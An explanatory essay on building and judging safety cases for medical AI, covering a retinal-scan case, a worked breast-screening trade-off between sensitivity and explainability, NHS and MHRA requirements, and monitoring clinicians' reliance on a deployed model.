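Picardi and Habli wanted to make the clinical context clear as well as report that a system had exceeded a performance measure, so their diagram places the 14,884 training scans, the 997 test scans, and the experts' three to 21 years of experience beside the claims they support. They limit those claims to the referral pathway at Moorfields because there was no evidence that the results would hold elsewhere.

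Laying out the argument this way also makes its weak points easier to find. One claim is that the tissue maps do not depend on the make of scanner. The evidence is an AUC of 99.21% on one device and 99.93% on another, but these figures are for urgent referral, the final output, and don't measure the maps directly. The second device also contributed only 116 test scans. Picardi and Habli don't comment on the mismatch between claim and evidence, but a reviewer can quickly see it in the diagram.

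Picardi and Habli used a diamond to mark as undeveloped the claim that clinicians can view the tissue map and so understand the basis for a referral. Clinicians could view the map, but nobody had established how well it worked for them or how far they accepted it. The step from the map to the referral also remained opaque. Picardi and Habli did not address patient safety directly, and they left open how an argument should handle unquantifiable human and organisational factors.

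They noticed that both halves of the case had the same structure and drew it as a preliminary pattern consisting of a performance claim, its evidence, and boxes for the technology, the setting, the benchmark and the three sets of data. A developer could fill in every box without addressing whether clinicians understand the output. York researchers continued to develop such patterns. *A Pattern for Arguing the Assurance of Machine Learning* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2019) dealt with medical diagnosis, and *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems* (Picardi, Paterson and colleagues) dealt with safety-related systems in general. AMLAS at least reserves a place for other types of requirement, but it does not supply the argument for them.

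### Does a safety case only confirm a decision already taken?

Picardi and Habli built their case entirely from the results of a finished study, which was reasonable for a research exercise. A manufacturer that does the same with its own product has already decided to sell it, and will look for evidence to support a top claim it wants to be true. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has criticised safety cases in general, arguing that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is. For example, after a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and 14 people died, an official review found that those preparing its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and had treated the work as paperwork.

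Even so, deciding without a safety case is usually worse. The hospital will decide about the second reader either way, and without a safety case it will probably rely on the headline metric and on reasons that nobody wrote down. Outsiders can challenge a written argument. For example, the diamond in the retinal case marks that nobody knows whether clinicians find the output useful, while a paper that reports only an AUC has no obvious place to admit this.

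Independent assessment works only if the assessor is competent. Picardi and Habli cite Tim Kelly, another safety engineer, on the "imbalance of skills" between the developers of a new technology and its independent assessors. They also worried that regulators might not be ready to appraise machine learning.

The objection is therefore strong against a safety case written just before launch, and weaker against one developed alongside the model, as AMLAS intends. A team can reduce the bias further by setting every acceptance rule before testing and by asking someone outside the project to fill in the column of doubts. For each claim, the team could also write down a result that would make them withdraw it.

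### Four more missed cancers

Suppose the manufacturer has a second version of the model that is easier to understand but misses four more cancers in 10,000 women, 100 of whom have cancer. The hospital requires a sensitivity of at least 88% and wants radiologists to be able to describe the suspicious feature in at least 90 of 100 marked regions. The numbers are illustrative.

| | Original version | Explainable version |
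|---|---|---|
| Cancers the model finds, out of 100 | 90 | 86 |
| Marked regions that radiologists can describe, out of 100 | 70 | 93 |

The difference may be partly chance. Even if the original version found all four disputed cancers and the explainable version found none that the original missed, two equally good models would differ by that much about one time in eight. A larger test on known cancers would be worth running before anyone gives up either property. If the difference is real, the hospital can choose in several ways.

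**One approach is to set a minimum for every requirement.** Both versions fail under this rule, each on a different requirement, so the manufacturer has to improve the model or the hospital keeps its two human readers. The rule is easy to audit and protects whatever the hospital has decided never to trade, but it depends on where the minimums come from. Hawkins and colleagues list three sources for criteria of acceptable risk: an existing system (here, the two human readers), existing standards, and the views of people who know the setting. If somebody lowers the 88% minimum to 85% after seeing the results, the explainable version passes, the original still fails, and the four cancers no longer affect the decision.

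**The team can give each requirement a weight.** The explainable version finds four fewer cancers but gives 23 more regions that radiologists can describe. It scores higher overall if one cancer counts as much as five regions, but lower if one cancer counts as much as six. Setting weights makes people state a trade-off they might otherwise make without noticing. But few radiologists could say whether five or six is right, and the question is slightly absurd, because the main reason for wanting a recognisable region is to stop a senior reader from dismissing a real cancer. The team can test how many of these dismissals recognisable regions prevent.

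**One option is to ask a named clinician or panel for a reasoned decision.** A panel can ask what happens to the women, which the minimums and weights do not cover. For example, it might request a reader test of the whole service, in which the senior reader settles every disagreement between the model and the first reader.

| Illustrative cancers, out of 100 | Original version | Explainable version |
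|---|---|---|
| Found by both the first reader and the model | 74 | 71 |
| Found only by the first reader, and upheld by the senior reader | 7 of 8 | 10 of 11 |
| Found only by the model, and upheld by the senior reader | 10 of 16 | 13 of 15 |
| Found by neither | 2 | 3 |
| Women with cancer whom the service recalls | 91 | 94 |

The explainable model misses four more cancers than the original, but the service misses three fewer, because the senior reader dismisses fewer of the model's correct findings. If the explanations made no difference to her, she would uphold about nine of the 15, and the service would find 90 cancers, one fewer than with the original. So giving up some of the model's accuracy for explainability could help the service find more cancers, or cause a much smaller loss than the model's sensitivity suggests.

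Two panels may decide the same case differently, and a panel can find good reasons for whatever it already preferred. A panel should therefore record the reasons for its decision, any dissent, and what finding would reopen the decision.

The best procedure is probably to set a few minimums for what the hospital will not compromise on, then have a panel choose among the versions that pass, using weights only to check its choice. In this example, the minimum sensitivity should apply to the service as well as to the model. A panel that prefers the explainable version should be willing to say how many missed cancers would change its mind.

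### Who is responsible in England

The manufacturer makes its safety case under DCB0129, and the hospital makes its own under DCB0160. NHS England's papers for the 2026 review list the current versions as DCB0129 4.2 and DCB0160 3.2, published under section 250 of the Health and Social Care Act 2012. The consultation on revising these standards followed 11 focus groups with manufacturers, providers and clinical safety officers, according to the Safety-Critical Systems Club.

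The maker must assess the clinical risks, provide evidence that it manages them, and present its findings to the adopter, as the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* explains. It must also plan for maintenance and for taking the product out of use. Many makers of medical devices already follow ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risks, but the Service says this does not replace complying with DCB0129.

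This division matters a great deal for a soft constraint such as reliance. The manufacturer can run the reader test and design the screen, but only the hospital controls how many images a radiologist reads in an hour, whether she really records her own opinion first, and who trains her. The manufacturer's safety case should list these conditions as assumptions, and the hospital's should contain evidence that they hold. Otherwise each organisation may believe that the other has dealt with automation bias.

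Contracts do not remove the hospital's responsibility. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, which covers software that listens to consultations and drafts notes, warns that an NHS organisation may still be liable for claims because it cannot delegate its duty of care to the patient. It also describes the law on AI liability as complex and largely untested.

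### What regulators accept as evidence

The UK's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), has explored the choice of metrics in its AI Airlock, a programme for working through unsettled questions with manufacturers. The second phase involved seven products. According to the *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), established metrics such as sensitivity and specificity still apply, but manufacturers should justify their choice of metrics by the device's design, its clinical context and what they compare it with.

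One of the products, PANProfiler, predicts a biomarker of bowel cancer from images of tissue. Accuracy metrics make sense if there is a true answer to compare with, but if the comparison is itself an imperfect test, it may be better to report how often the two agree. The manufacturer also proposed a "test replacement rate", the share of cases in which the product gives a definite result and could replace a laboratory test. A hospital would want to know this rate, although it isn't a standard measure of diagnostic performance.

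Another product, TORTUS, drafts clinical notes. A guardrail against manipulation by users worked well in virtual tests but had no significant effect in real use, because clinicians weren't trying to manipulate the system. Tests of soft constraints can also mislead developers if they measure users' reliance using only absurdly wrong advice.

The MHRA is open to qualitative evidence for some purposes but not others. *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, published by the MHRA, records that participants broadly agreed that performance metrics should be objective and quantitative, but said that explainability needs both quantitative and qualitative information. The AI Airlock programme report describes a similar preference. It also distinguishes a regulator's need to know how the model works overall from a clinician's need to know why it produced a particular result and when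 to challenge it. Neither document is binding. The MHRA states that the programme report is not formal guidance, and the workshop findings are not its policy.

NHS England's advice on note-taking software is more practical. The first version came out in April 2025 (HTN, *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption*, 2025), and a second has since replaced it. NHS England wants organisations to define metrics for accuracy, reliability and uptime. It also expects them to audit the notes, review incident reports, and ask the supplier for validation by clinicians, all of which involve qualitative judgement.

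Its main safeguard is that users review and approve every output before anyone acts on it. But it also lists over-reliance as a risk, and the Airlock findings suggest that the two are connected. TORTUS reached a precision of 0.989 in real use, or roughly one error in 90 items, and workshop participants expected users to check less carefully as a product proved reliable. The MHRA concludes that treating human oversight as a fixed safety control may be inadequate. Compliance with a rule that somebody must approve each note is easy to check, but it doesn't establish that the person read the note.

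The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled device software in January 2025. It covers the whole life of a product and combines numerical performance validation with evidence about how people use the device. The most obvious place for qualitative evidence is in usability studies, which include observations and interviews. As in the UK, this evidence supplements the performance figures and cannot replace them.

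### Watching a soft constraint in use

Sensitivity is hard to monitor in breast screening because a missed cancer may not be discovered for years. A woman whom the service wrongly sends home may learn that she has cancer only when she notices a lump or returns for her next screening, normally three years later in England. Data on reliance are easier to collect, since the software can log what readers do every day, but the logs are hard to interpret.

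The overall override rate, the share of the model's recommendations that readers reject, is a poor measure by itself. If it falls from 40% to 25% of disputed cases, the model may have improved or readers may have stopped checking its recommendations. A more useful measure is how often a senior reader abandons her own "recall" reading after seeing that the model disagrees. Suppose readers do this in 24 of 200 cases in the first three months (illustrative figures). If nothing changes, the number in later quarters will usually lie between about 15 and 33, so 34 would be a reasonable point at which to investigate.

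The MHRA warns that a statistically detectable change may not be clinically important, so the hospital should also work out what ten extra abandoned readings would mean for patients. If one in 20 of these women has cancer, and readers are no better than chance at choosing which readings to abandon, the service would miss about two more cancers a year. Most hospitals would surely want to investigate that. A fall in abandoned readings to almost zero also deserves attention, because it may mean that readers now ignore the model.

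Participants in the Airlock suggested review time and the extent of users' edits as indirect signs of how carefully people check. For the second reader, if the time before the first entry fell from a minute to ten seconds, that would suggest that readers are just unlocking the display. But readers also get faster with experience, so these signs are better used as a reason to look at cases than as proof of a problem.

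Incident reports add details that no log contains, such as a reader's account of why she deferred to the system. NHS England expects hospitals to report safety concerns through their local systems, which feed a national database, and to report concerns about medical devices to the MHRA through its Yellow Card scheme. But automation bias produces few reports, because the person who followed the wrong advice usually doesn't know it was wrong. A lack of reports is therefore weak evidence that people are relying on the system safely.

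For this reason, somebody has to review cases regularly. A radiologist who did not read the original images might examine 50 disputed cases each quarter, chosen at random, plus every cancer the service later learns it missed. If she finds nothing wrong in the 50, the true rate of problems could still be as high as 7%, so the sample is too small to certify safety. The review is meant to find problems that the metrics don't measure. NHS England advises organisations to collect and analyse their monitoring data independently of the manufacturer, and to compare the supplier's reports with their own observations. Once a year, the hospital could also repeat the wrong-advice test on new cases.

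The safety case should say in advance what makes the hospital reconsider its decision. For the second reader, the list might be:

- abandoned readings reach the agreed limit, or fall almost to zero;
- a reviewer identifies a hazard that the safety case doesn't cover;
- a woman comes to serious harm after a reader followed wrong advice;
- the manufacturer changes the model, or the hospital changes its X-ray machines;
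- the hospital changes how people work with the model.

The last item is easy to forget because the software stays the same. With DeepX, a skin cancer product in the Airlock, the question arose of whether clinicians could gradually confirm its outputs less often. The MHRA notes that such a change may alter the product's risks even if the model is unchanged. If the breast screening service stopped asking senior readers to record their own opinion first, the evidence in its reliance argument would no longer apply.

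People reconsidering the evidence must also be able to block an update or stop using the model. In the Airlock's plan for an NHS tool that summarises patients' records at discharge, a planned update cannot go ahead if it fails the agreed checks. Stopping a model already in use is harder. The model used as second reader replaced a radiologist, and after two years the hospital may no longer have enough radiologists to read every mammogram twice. If it has no plan for finding more, its staff will be under pressure to explain away any result that would mean switching the model off.
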